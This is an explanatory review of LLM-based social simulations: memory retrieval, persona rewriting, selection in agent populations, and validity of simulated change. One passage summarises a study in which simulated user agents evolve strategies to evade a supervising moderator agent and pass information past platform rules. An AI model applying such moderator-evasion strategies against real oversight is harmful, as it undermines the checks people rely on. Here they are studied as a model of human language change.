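# Evolvable social simulation: how populations of LLM agents change over time, and how to tell whether the change is realistic

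## What an LLM social simulation is and what in it can change

An LLM social simulation is a computer model of a group of people in which a large language model (LLM) writes what each simulated person does. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Researchers use these simulations to study how opinions spread, how markets behave or what effects a policy has, mostly where studying real people would be slow, expensive or ethically difficult. In each round of a simulation, the simulated people observe something and act, and the program updates their states. In some simulations, they also change over the rounds. For example, a job seeker rejected by ten employers may start asking for a lower salary and keep asking for it in later rounds. Real people do this too, but at a certain speed and for certain reasons, and some never do. So even when every reply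 in a simulation is plausible, the simulated people may change at the wrong speed or for the wrong reasons, or too many or too few of them may change.

### Agent-based models before LLMs

LLM social simulation builds on agent-based modelling, a method decades older than LLMs. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) describes it as a computational method that represents the behaviour of individuals to study social phenomena, and reviews its use in research on markets, labour, development and public policy. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists the three parts of an agent-based model as agents, an environment and interactions. Agents have attributes and some procedure for making decisions. The environment holds everything around them, from physical space to the state of the economy. Interactions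 connect agents with one another and with the environment. The modeller specifies these parts, runs the program and looks at the pattern the whole population produces.

Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from the early 1970s, is the usual example. Each household looks at the racial composition of its neighbourhood and moves if it is dissatisfied. Segregated districts form even when the households are fairly tolerant. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that models of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern but not that it is necessary, because several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Schelling's model produces segregation from household preferences alone. Other accounts attribute segregation in real cities to structural racism, white flight and redlining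 (the refusal of credit to whole districts), and a good match between the model's map and a real one is not enough to tell which account is correct.

Simulated agents that change also predate LLMs. *Artificial economic life* (Palmer, Arthur and colleagues, 1994) describes an artificial stock market in which independent, adaptive traders buy and sell on a central exchange. The traders learned by a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate rules, scores each by its results, and replaces the weak ones with altered or recombined copies of the strong ones. Conventional theory at the time assumed that traders had rational expectations and looked for the equilibrium they would reach. In the artificial market, prices did not necessarily settle, and there could be bubbles, crashes and persistently heavy trading. The idea that a population's own learning can drive its history was therefore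 well established thirty years ago, in models whose rules were simple enough for a researcher to read.

The individual agent was the weak point of simulations before LLMs. Larooij and Törnberg recount that theorists described agents as intelligent and adaptive, but most actual agents followed if-then rules or a simple optimisation, with little room for beliefs, memories or stories. An agent designed for one setting was also of little use in another. Gao and colleagues give the example of an agent that works in a simulated financial market but fails completely in a simulated social campaign. An LLM offers a way around both problems, because a single model can answer in character in almost any situation that can be put into words. However, it is harder to see how an LLM agent reaches its decisions. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that the agent's decision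 mechanism sits in opaque model weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and that prompts only condition it from outside.

### A simulated job market

An LLM agent is a simulated person whose actions an LLM writes from a description, a memory and a current situation. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose simulator with 50 ready-made scenarios, uses a job market with two types of agent as its worked example. A job seeker has skills, education, experience, a salary expectation, a reservation wage (the lowest pay the person would accept), an attitude to risk and a negotiating style. An employer has an industry, a size, hiring criteria, a way of screening applicants and possibly some biases. An agent's persona is the text that describes to the LLM whom the agent represents. Other agents can see some parts of it, such as occupation, while other parts, such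 as personality, stay private and only influence behaviour. The environment around the agents has its own variables, including how tight the labour market is, which skills are in demand and what the regulations allow.

Suppose one job seeker is a bookkeeper with eight years of experience and two rejections so far. A round then goes roughly as follows.

1. The environment opens the round with a start event, and a set of job postings reaches the bookkeeper. The postings, together with any news about the economy, are the agent's observation.
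2. The simulator searches the agent's memory, which holds a record of earlier rounds, and picks out entries by criteria such as recency, importance and relevance. The two rejections are likely to come up.
3. The simulator puts persona, retrieved memories and observation into one prompt, along with an instruction about what kind of answer it needs, and sends the prompt to the LLM. It may ask for a plan first.
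4. The LLM returns text, and the simulator translates the text into an action: the bookkeeper applies for one of the posts.
5. The application triggers an employer agent, which screens the candidates through a prompt of its own.
6. The simulator writes the outcome into the memories of those involved and adjusts the environment, for example by removing a vacancy. When all agents have finished, the next round begins.

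How much of this the LLM controls varies widely. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates workers facing automation. An employed agent replies with a single word, Resist, Migrate, Upgrade or Exit, and an unemployed one with Seek or Remain. The prompt includes the agent's role, its past actions and the current state of the environment, which can include news that colleagues have lost their jobs. Fixed rules then determine what happens to the agent. If it answers Upgrade, it counts as having acquired skills that complement AI, and its wage rises; if it answers Exit, it becomes unemployed. How often agents choose to upgrade therefore comes from the LLM, but the resulting wage increase comes from rules the researchers wrote.

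### One notation for everything that can change

A single line covers all of these designs. Agent *i* at round *t* acts according to

*b* = *f*(persona, observation, memory)

where *b* is the agent's behaviour and *f* is the step from prompt to action. The LLM that runs *f* is the backbone model, and often one backbone model serves every agent in the simulation. LLMs are stochastic, so *b* is a draw from a range of possible actions, and the same bookkeeper with the same postings may apply in one run and wait in the next.

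Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give a fuller formal definition. They combine an agent's beliefs, preferences and memory into one "mental state". The agent's action depends on its observation, its mental state and the configuration of the LLM (the model version, prompt template and tools). After the action, one function updates each agent's mental state, and another updates the environment and the network of contacts. Two more functions decide who acts in each round and who sees what. Separating these functions shows where change can enter the simulation.

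A broad definition of evolution suits this field: any lasting change in how simulated agents behave, whether it comes from selection of the fittest or another mechanism. The change most often happens in memory, because memory grows every round unless someone stops it. Our bookkeeper's persona and *f* stay the same, but after six rejections the prompt contains a record of all six, which may be enough to lower the bookkeeper's salary demand. *Generative Agents*, which simulated a small town of 25 inhabitants in 2023, made this memory design popular.

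The persona can also change. Wang and colleagues let profile attributes shift during a run, and they tested their simulator on Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, in which agents adopt traits from their neighbours. They placed 100 agents on a grid and gave each of them five cultural features with five possible values. An LLM determined the interactions from the agents' profiles. By round 60, neighbours shared on average more than half of their features, while the number of distinct cultural regions levelled off at about 35 to 40. Axelrod's theory predicts this combination of local agreement and lasting diversity. The result is evidence that LLM agents can reproduce a theory's pattern of change, which is weaker than evidence that they can reproduce a change recorded in a real population.

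The mix of agents can change even if no individual agent does. For example, if the simulator removes the least successful job seekers after a number of rounds and copies the most successful, the average salary demand will change although no agent has learned anything. The rounds between two such replacements are called a generation.

Changing the weights of the backbone model changes *f* itself. *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ran all the agents in its experiments on one model, LLaMA3-8B. When agents share a model like this, any retraining affects the bookkeeper, the other job seekers and the employers at once, including agents whose behaviour gave no reason to retrain.

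The last place a simulation can change is the environment, which is easy to overlook because a change there alters behaviour without altering any agent. In a recession the bookkeeper sees fewer postings and accepts a worse job, yet might behave exactly as before if the old postings came back. Li and Tao argue that the environment is often the dominant cause of collective outcomes in real settings. The same people, with the same preferences, can reach very different outcomes under a different recommendation algorithm, voting rule or pricing mechanism. Li and Tao acknowledge the worry that detailed rules fix the result in advance and leave LLM agents only to narrate it, but they answer that leaving the rules out keeps the assumptions in the prompts and the order of turns, where they go unexamined. That seems right, especially for simulations that run for many rounds, because a small unstated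 assumption affects every round.

### Two meanings of "evolvable"

"Evolvable" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the agents change during a run, as people do, or that someone, or some program, corrects the simulator between rounds or between runs to make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues use the second meaning when they list "evolvable simulation" as one of the five main features of YuLan-OneSim, which takes in feedback on its outputs and retrains the backbone model on it. GenSim has a similar feature, which Tang and colleagues label "self-evolution" in the table that compares their platform with earlier ones. Both teams have good reason to include such corrections, because mistakes in early rounds can accumulate and grow in later ones. But the YuLan-OneSim paper also uses the first meaning, in its statement that profile attributes "evolve" as a simulation progresses.

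The confusion matters because the two kinds of change support different conclusions, even though they could look identical on a graph. Suppose the average salary demand in a simulated job market falls by a tenth over five rounds. If the weights stayed fixed and the agents accumulated rejections, the fall implies that real job seekers lower their demands by about this much, this fast, after being rejected, which labour economists could check. If the simulator retrained its model between rounds, the fall may mean only that the judge of the outputs, often another LLM, rated the earlier demands as unreasonable and the new weights produce lower ones. In that case, the fall reflects a repair to the model and is not evidence of how job seekers learn.

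This is a real possibility because in GenSim's multi-round experiment, Tang and colleagues retrained the model on one round and used the new version to simulate the next. Retraining may make later rounds more accurate, but a trend across the rounds can then no longer be read as change in the simulated population. The simplest precaution is to finish all corrections before a run begins and keep the weights fixed until it ends.

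A change in the simulation represents human change if the researcher presents it as something that happens to people, whatever the mechanism. Retraining can represent human learning if the training data record how people changed, and rewriting a persona can be a repair if the researcher does it because the agent was behaving implausibly.

### How accurate is accurate enough

For both kinds of change, the standard criterion in the simulation literature for what a simulation has to get right is operational validity. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, tests for it by checking whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, across the conditions in which people mean to use it. Validity therefore depends on the purpose and the conditions as well as the model. A job-market simulation may be valid for ranking two hiring policies but not for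 forecasting unemployment, or valid in a boom but not in a slump. Sargent advises modellers to set the required accuracy before they build the model or very early on, which guards against declaring whatever accuracy they reach to be sufficient.

*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, gives current LLM simulations the modest purpose of helping to generate and stress-test hypotheses about how labour markets respond, as a complement to existing methods. A simulation can do this while being wrong about many details. Claims about change need stronger evidence because they concern a trajectory, the sequence of states that an agent or a population passes through, and a model can reach the right final state by the wrong route. Wang and colleagues simulated the Brazilian property market for twelve rounds, one for each month of a year, and compared the resulting prices with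 the actual distribution of rents in 2020. The two distributions had similar peaks and a similar long tail, with some shortfall in the middle range. This is a fair test of the distribution, but it does not show whether the simulated market moved from month to month as the real one did.

Sargent adds that verification and validation must start again whenever the model changes, which directly affects simulators with built-in correction. If a simulator retrains its backbone model after every round, a successful test in round one does not validate the model used in round five. Changes in memory or persona do not require starting again if they follow an update procedure that was part of the model from the start, because a test of the whole run also tests that procedure.

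Anyone who builds a simulation with changing agents has to make the same few design choices, whichever part changes. The table lists the usual options.

| What changes | What triggers the change | Signal that guides it | Whom it affects | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Each observation or action | Recency, importance and relevance of past events | One agent | Yes, by deleting or restoring entries, though other agents still remember what this one did |
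| Persona | An event, an encounter or a scheduled rewriting step | The agent's recent experience, or a rule from social theory | One agent | Yes, if the simulator keeps the earlier text |
| Mix of agents | The end of a generation | A measure of success, such as income | The population as a whole; survivors may stay as they were | Only with saved copies of the removed agents |
| Weights of the backbone model | A batch of scored or corrected outputs, or a new set of human records | Verdicts of an LLM judge or of people, or the recorded behaviour | Every agent that shares the model | Only as a whole, by reloading the earlier weights |
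| Environment | The agents' combined actions, or an intervention by the researcher | Transition rules or outside data | Every agent exposed to the changed part | Variables are easy to reset; the agents' memories of the episode remain |

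## Agents that change through memory and rewritten personas

When an agent changes through its memory or persona, only the text in its prompt changes, and the weights of the backbone model stay the same. A language model usually writes the new text and later receives it as input, so an invented detail or a hasty conclusion can enter the agent's history and influence much of its later behavior.

### The memory loop of Generative Agents

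*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) ran a small town called Smallville for two simulated days, and many later memory designs derive from the one it used. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the agents' actions. That model is long out of date, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches social simulation with the same design, a loop of four steps.

1. The program records whatever an agent perceives in a "memory stream", a list of short sentences, each with its time of creation and the time of its last retrieval.
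2. As it stores a memory, the program asks the LLM to rate its importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up).
3. When the agent has to act, the program scores all memories against the current situation and puts the highest-ranking ones into the prompt, as many as fit.
4. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the agent reflects. The LLM reads the 100 latest records and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the LLM draws general insights from them, citing the records it used. The insights go back into the stream as new memories.

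The retrieval score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

*score* = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). The program rescales each of the three quantities to run from 0 for the lowest value among the agent's memories to 1 for the highest. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

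Suppose the bookkeeper from the simulated job market has four memories and is about to name a salary in a new application. The numbers are invented, and each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer rejected the bookkeeper and called the salary demand too high | 48 | 0.786 → 0.73 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.73 |
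| A form letter brought another rejection | 10 | 0.951 → 0.94 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 2.19 |
| A former employer agreed to a raise | 300 | 0.222 → 0.00 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.90 | 1.65 |
| The bookkeeper ate breakfast | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes the two rejections and leaves out the raise, although the raise is more important and more relevant than the form letter. Without the recency term, the raise would outscore the form letter 1.65 to 1.25. How fast the bookkeeper loses confidence therefore depends partly on the number 0.995, which the paper doesn't support with evidence from human forgetting. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so the two rejections enter the next round as fresh memories while the raise's recency score keeps falling. The textbook warns that a subtle change in memory weighting can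 fundamentally alter how an agent acts, and it has readers build agents with a negativity bias to see this effect.

Reflection turns several memories into a general statement. One Smallville agent, a student called Klaus, had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflections, the agent picked the neighbour Klaus met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. With reflections, including one that Klaus was passionate about research, it picked a fellow researcher. The bookkeeper might similarly conclude that the salary demand is too high and cite both rejections as evidence. The program would then store this conclusion beside the events and retrieve it by the same score, without checking whether the form letter had anything to do with salary.

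Over the two days in Smallville, the number of agents who knew that one of them was running for mayor rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about a Valentine's Day party rose from one to thirteen. The researchers traced every such report to a conversation in the agent's memory. They also asked 100 people to rank interview answers by believability. On a rating scale similar to the one used in chess, the full design scored 29.9, a version without reflections 26.9, and a version without any of the stored memories 21.2. Crowdworkers who answered in character scored 23.0. All versions answered from the same run, which the full design had produced, so the comparison shows that memory and reflection help an agent give a believable account of its past, but not how agents with a different memory would have developed or whether real villagers would have changed in the same way.

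Two kinds of error appeared even in this small test. Isabella, the agent who organised the party, knew about the candidacy but added that the candidate would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. She also rarely turned down other agents' ideas for the party, and by the end she claimed a strong interest in literature that was not part of her original character. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that makes models follow requests and tends to make them polite. If they were right, Isabella's interests changed because the model was trained to be polite, which is a poor reason for a simulated person to change.

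### Rewriting the persona in EvoAgents

*EvoAgents* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make agents' personalities change, whereas Isabella's character changed as a side effect. The agents start with scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. They then change in three layers, each slower than the one before.

1. **Emotion:** After an action, the program decides whether the agent should feel something. If so, the LLM generates the emotion, and the program records how pleasant and intense it is and how long it lasts.
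2. **State:** When a countdown reaches zero, the LLM proposes a new state, which influences the agent's plans. The program compares the proposal with the agent's past emotions, weighted by duration and intensity, and a threshold decides whether the new state takes effect.
3. **Personality:** A second countdown triggers a proposal for a new personality entry, which the program compares with the agent's past states in the same way.

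The comparison is meant to keep an agent's personality consistent with its experience. Li and colleagues describe it as a similarity score, but their printed formula measures the distance between a proposed change and the agent's past, and the change passes if that distance is large enough. Taken literally, this lets through the changes that fit the agent's history worst.

The design was tried in SmallClassroom, a simulated class of eight students and one teacher. The scenario follows the Pygmalion effect, the idea that teachers' expectations influence how students perform. The teacher's context hinted at a preference for some students. The simulation ran for 30,240 steps, with 279 conversations and an average of 13 personality cycles.

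To rate personality, the program periodically gave the backbone model questions from the BFI-2, a standard personality questionnaire, along with the agent's memories and emotional history, and converted the answers into scores. Sensibly, the agents never saw their own scores. But no human rated the students, and the model that wrote the teacher's encouragement also filled in the questionnaire for the encouraged student. Automatic tools rated the dialogue as less neutral in tone than with the Smallville design (0.682 against 0.754) but slightly less varied, despite the paper's claim of greater diversity. Li and colleagues also compared emotions and states with labelled dialogues from the sitcom *Friends*, a dataset that contains no information on personality change.

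The evidence for the Pygmalion effect itself is weak. Of the seven traits in the results table, three (sociability, compassion and responsibility) changed differently in the two groups at the usual 5% significance level, with p-values from 0.029 to 0.049. A standard correction for seven comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007, which none of the three meets. The clearest result is a correlation of 0.91 between a student's group and the number of conversations the teacher started, but this follows almost directly from the preference in the teacher's context.

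*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) tests simulated change against human data. It gave 300 simulated employees fixed identities and six days of events at work, and had 34 language models report each employee's engagement, psychological safety, creativity and trust in the team at the end of every day. It then compared these reports with published norms. On average, the models got the direction of established relations right 84% of the time, for example that conscientious people are more engaged. In 26 of the models, the balance between differences among people and changes within a person was also roughly the same as in human data. But the models had trouble reproducing how one person's states rise and fall together from day to day, and larger models were no better at this. Six days are too few to observe a change of personality, so the models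 had this trouble with a simpler task than the one EvoAgents attempts.

### From robbery to order in Artificial Leviathan

A whole society can appear to change through memory alone. The scenario in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people in a lawless "state of nature" would submit to a sovereign in exchange for safety. Nine agents, all run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, each began with 2 units of food and 10 of land and consumed 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could concede and become the robber's subordinate, or resist, with a chance of winning that depended on relative strength. The prompt included the last 30 events the agent had taken part in.

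In all four baseline runs, every agent came under a single ruler. In one run, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs, most with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before the agents came under one ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%.

The agents may not have learned much of this. Concession is permanent, and an agent that concedes brings all its subordinates with it. Each concession between two independent agents reduces the number of independent agents by one, and no rule increases it. After eight concessions, one ruler is left. As long as agents keep conceding, events can affect only who rules and how long it takes.

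The prompts also tell the agents much of what they go on to do. They tell a hungry agent that it has to rob. They tell a robbery victim that it would not want to concede to someone it has never lost to, and that resistance stops being the correct option after many defeats. They tell a subordinate that it must accept whatever its superior does and cannot act against that superior, so part of the later peace follows directly from this rule. Dai and colleagues attribute the complete absence of donations to the self-interest in the prompts, and the same explanation fits the concessions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of validity criteria for LLM societies, treats an outcome that the system prompt determines in advance as a methodological artefact. *Too Human to Model* (2025) similarly argues that prompting agents with explicit decision criteria reduces the simulation to a rule-based model.

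Memory did make a difference, however. Societies whose agents had longer memories tended to reach a single ruler sooner (a correlation of −0.38 over 83 runs). With a memory of one day, this took more than 90 days on average, if it happened at all. Robbers also waited longer before their next attempt when the victim had resisted. The agents evidently used past events, but the prompt included advice on how to use them. Agents were supposed to concede after many defeats, and an agent that remembers only yesterday cannot know of that many. The study lacks a run with the same memory but no advice about when to concede. The outcome also depended on a technical setting. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable answers, the agents did nothing but rob and resist.

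*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar event log with better controls. Five agents, run on small recent models, use up energy with every word they generate and gain it by answering exam questions. Each sees a record of its last ten rounds. The researchers ran the society with and without memory, using the same five random seeds, and gave the agents either a competitive or a cooperative goal. This makes it possible to separate the effect of experience from the effect of an instruction. Memory helped agents judge which questions were worth the risk, while agents donated energy to revive exhausted ones when the prompt asked for the highest total energy of the group.

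### Which errors each design invites

A bounded memory needs little compute and is easy to inspect. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps an agent's last eight actions by default. But the agent can forget abruptly. Once the rejections drop out of the window, the bookkeeper may ask for the old salary again. Having no memory is worse. *SimGym* (2026) simulates online shoppers to predict how a change to a shop's website affects what people put in their baskets. Its agents matched the direction of the human response in 77% of cases with a memory of the current session and in 42% without it, largely because the agents without memory got stuck in loops on the site. This is good evidence that memory helps within one shopping session, but not that it helps over months.

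An agent with unlimited memory depends on retrieval, which can bring up an episode that only superficially resembles the present. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industry agents, reports that LLM agents tend to repeat what they did in similar situations, so early mistakes can grow. More knowledge can also make agents' ordinary choices stranger. As Smallville's agents learned about more places, some started going to the bar for lunch.

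Long simulations have to compress their records. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran five agents through a simulated year on a model with 8 billion parameters. The program kept full logs of the last five weeks, summaries of about 200 words for earlier weeks, and entries of about 50 words for the oldest periods. In the original Agentopia, a simulation of 100 agents over ten years, agents keep diaries and decide what to copy into permanent notes, and older details they don't copy disappear from the prompt. In Luo's short trial runs, the agents began repeating their reflections word for word after three to five weeks. The repetition stopped once Luo randomised the review questions. Two of the three full runs completed the year, and the third reached the model's context limit in week 51. A run without the layered memory also completed the year, but Luo did not compare the agents'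 behaviour in the two conditions, so the effect of the summaries is still unknown.

Summaries typically cause errors when an agent writes a false one and later retrieves it as fact. Agents tend to treat stored memories as accurate without checking them (*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, 2025). Deleting the false summary may not help. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how an agent draws a wrong rule from its experience, acts on it and so creates new records of the wrong action, which can produce the same rule when they are next summarized. They tested different kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks with three recent models. On average, agents with raw records succeeded in 53.5% of tasks, agents with stored rules and summaries in 49.0%, and agents with both in 49.3%. The best design, at 59.9%, kept raw records, derived advice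 from them when a task called for it and then discarded the advice.

These tasks had right answers, but most decisions in a simulated society do not. Real job seekers also draw false lessons from rejections, so a simulation that prevented all such mistakes would be unrealistic. The reason to keep raw records in a social simulation is instead that they let the researcher compare what the bookkeeper believes with what happened, and find the summary where the two first differed.

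A false memory can also spread through a society of agents. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) surrounds an agent with others who agree on a false answer, including one who invents supporting details and one who poses as an expert. In the long-term version of the test, the researchers question the agent again after the answer has entered its stored memory. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gives agents private memories and a shared, searchable web where they publish articles, and it tracks false claims after their inventors have left. It also cites an earlier study in which false testimony persisted among honest agents after the deceiver had gone. Correcting one agent's memory in such a population achieves little if the claim survives in other agents' memories and on the web.

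A fixed persona keeps an agent recognisable, but it can pull the agent back to its starting point. If the persona describes the bookkeeper as a confident negotiator, every prompt repeats this, even after fifty rejections. An editable persona can develop, but the model may build each version on its own earlier text. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) uses the term "self-locking" for agents whose memories and explanations of themselves come to dominate what they do next. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, keep both a fixed original identity and an editable current one, so the starting point is never lost.

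The last choice is when to revise. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) updates its agents once per simulated year, using a life event, the last ten summaries and a short account of the agent's earlier life. A fixed schedule can produce unwarranted changes, because a model prompted for an update will usually write one even when little has happened. An event trigger like the one in Smallville avoids revising agents whose lives are uneventful, but it makes the pace of change depend on how the model rates importance. If agents reflect when their events' ratings add up to 150, a model that gives events an average rating of 3 triggers reflection after about 50 events, and a model that gives them a 5 triggers it after 30. Replacing the first model with the second would make the population reflect two thirds more often, although nothing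 about the people it represents had changed.

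## Populations that change by selection and copying

At the end of each generation, selection replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of more successful ones. In some designs, all agents stay, and those with low scores imitate more successful ones instead. Either way, strategies that score well become more common.

### The replicator rule

Evolutionary game theory describes this process with the replicator rule:

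*next share* = *share* × *payoff* / *mean payoff*

Suppose 20% of the job seekers in a simulated job market negotiate hard and earn 3 units on average, while the other 80% accept the first offer and earn 2. The mean payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the share of hard negotiators becomes 0.2 × 3 / 2.2, or about 27%. If the payoffs stay the same, the share rises to 36%, 46% and 56% over the next three generations.

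However, a strategy's payoff often depends on how common each strategy is. If employers become wary of hard negotiators as hard negotiating spreads, it earns less, and its share stops growing once both strategies earn the same. The rule also assumes a very large population, exact copying, and no new strategies. Simulations with LLM agents usually break all three assumptions, because they have few agents and a language model rewrites what the agents pass on.

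### Text as the inherited material

In older genetic algorithms, such as the one in the artificial stock market of the 1990s, agents inherited short coded rules, and the program mutated them at random. LLM agents inherit text, such as a description of a strategy. Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, so designers have a language model write the altered copy or merge two texts into one. This makes evolution in plain language practical, but it biases the variation towards what the model tends to write.

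*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Ishimizu and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm of this kind. Two agents play users who try to exchange information, while a supervising agent ends any conversation that breaks the platform's rules. Each user agent has a pool of strategies written as short sentences, some for avoiding the supervisor and some for being understood. The strategies for avoiding the supervisor change as follows.

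1. **Scoring:** Each strategy gets a score based on how often it has worked and how often the agent has tried it.
2. **Selection:** The program draws four strategies for the round. The chance of drawing a strategy rises exponentially with its score.
3. **Crossover:** With a probability of 0.2, the LLM combines strategies from the rest of the pool into a new one.
4. **Mutation:** With a probability of 0.8, the LLM reads the log of recent violations and writes a new strategy in response.
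5. **Removal:** If the pool exceeds 20 strategies, the program deletes those with the lowest scores.

The score has two parts:

*score* = *successes* / *uses* + *c* · √(ln *total uses* / *uses*)

The first part is the success rate, and the second is a bonus for strategies the agent has rarely tried. With *c* set to 1 and 40 uses across the pool, a strategy that worked in 8 of 10 attempts scores 0.80 + 0.61 = 1.41. One that worked in 1 of 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 1.36 = 1.86, so it is more likely to be drawn. The bonus keeps the search from settling on a strategy too early, but the study gives no evidence that the size of the bonus matches how readily real users try new expressions.

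In this design, selection acts on the ideas inside each agent, and no agent dies. The algorithm is therefore better read as a model of one person learning by trial and error than of a changing population. The algorithm also mutates ideas in response to specific failures, much as a person would, rather than changing them blindly and leaving selection to filter the results.

Cai and colleagues ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each condition, with four language models and two scenarios, a password game and an illegal pet trade. Over the rounds, conversations lasted longer before the supervisor stopped them, and more of the information got through. Progress was uneven, and in the password game most models peaked around round 20, declined and then recovered. The researchers also compared the genetic algorithm with their earlier design, in which the LLM replaced the whole set of strategies at once.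 The earlier design sometimes did slightly better at first, but the genetic algorithm was clearly ahead after round 35. Unlike the earlier design, the genetic algorithm both keeps old strategies and chooses among them by score, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from selection. Testing a version that deleted strategies at random would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of keeping old strategies.

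Forty people rated some of the successful conversations. Average ratings were at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including whether such strategies could plausibly exist in the real world. The ratings cover only the finished strategies, so they aren't evidence that real users would develop them in the same order or at the same speed.

Sometimes selection is only a tool for building a simulator. In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues (2025) evolved rules for how agents should phrase their messages. They started with ten rules. In each of five iterations, they kept the best five and had an LLM write five new ones. The fitness score combined brevity with an LLM judge's ratings of expressiveness and fidelity to the persona. Simulations with the evolved language used over 20% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) and matched real social media data about as well as before. The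 five iterations don't represent time passing in a society, so they can't be judged as realistic or unrealistic social change.

### The donor game

The best-known study of selection among LLM agents, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), has 12 agents play the donor game, a standard test of indirect reciprocity (helping someone because others may then help you). Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents at random and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor gives up any amount it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone donates, but each agent can do better in the short run by keeping its units. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can judge a recipient only by reputation. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had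 given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

Before the first game, each agent writes a strategy. After the game, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are instructed to modify this advice into their own strategies. The process runs for ten generations. Every agent's prompt includes the goal of maximising its resources and the information that the better half will survive.

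Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. In the written strategies they print as examples, the opening donation rose from 40% to 62% with Claude and fell from 20% to 6% with GPT-4o. When donors could also spend resources to punish a recipient, Claude's populations did even better, while Gemini's punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with much less.

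Runs with the same model also differed. Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs, where the first generation donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average. It failed in the two runs that started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses if initial generosity is below some threshold. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the two runs that failed would be the two with the lowest starting donations one time in ten.

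It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations, about as many as expected by chance. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The populations may therefore have changed mainly because of how each model rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say that ruling it out would take a further experiment.

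*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the set-up on two other grounds. The program gives every donor an accurate record of the recipient's conduct, whereas real communities depend on gossip. The game also has a fixed end, so cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Vallinder and Hughes hid the number of rounds from the agents, which kept them from planning for the last one, but selection works on final resources whether or not the agents know when the game ends.

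### Sampling drift

Twelve agents are few enough for a strategy to take over by luck. Sampling drift is random change in the mix of strategies in a small population, and it occurs even when no strategy is better than another. (It is unrelated to the drift of agents away from the people they represent.)

Suppose that each agent in a new generation copies one randomly chosen agent from the old generation. Diversity here means the chance that two different agents have different strategies. Any two new agents have the same parent with probability 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the population, and then their strategies are identical. Otherwise they have two different parents, whose strategies differ as often as those of any two agents in the old generation. Expected diversity therefore falls by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* per generation:

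*diversity after t generations* = *initial diversity* × (1 − 1/*N*)^*t*

With 12 agents, the population keeps about 42% of its diversity after ten generations ((11/12)^10). With 100 agents it keeps about 90%, and with 1,000 agents about 99%. The donor game replaces only half its agents at a time, but the newcomers can learn from only six survivors. If survival were random and each newcomer copied one survivor exactly, only about 25% of the diversity would remain after ten generations.

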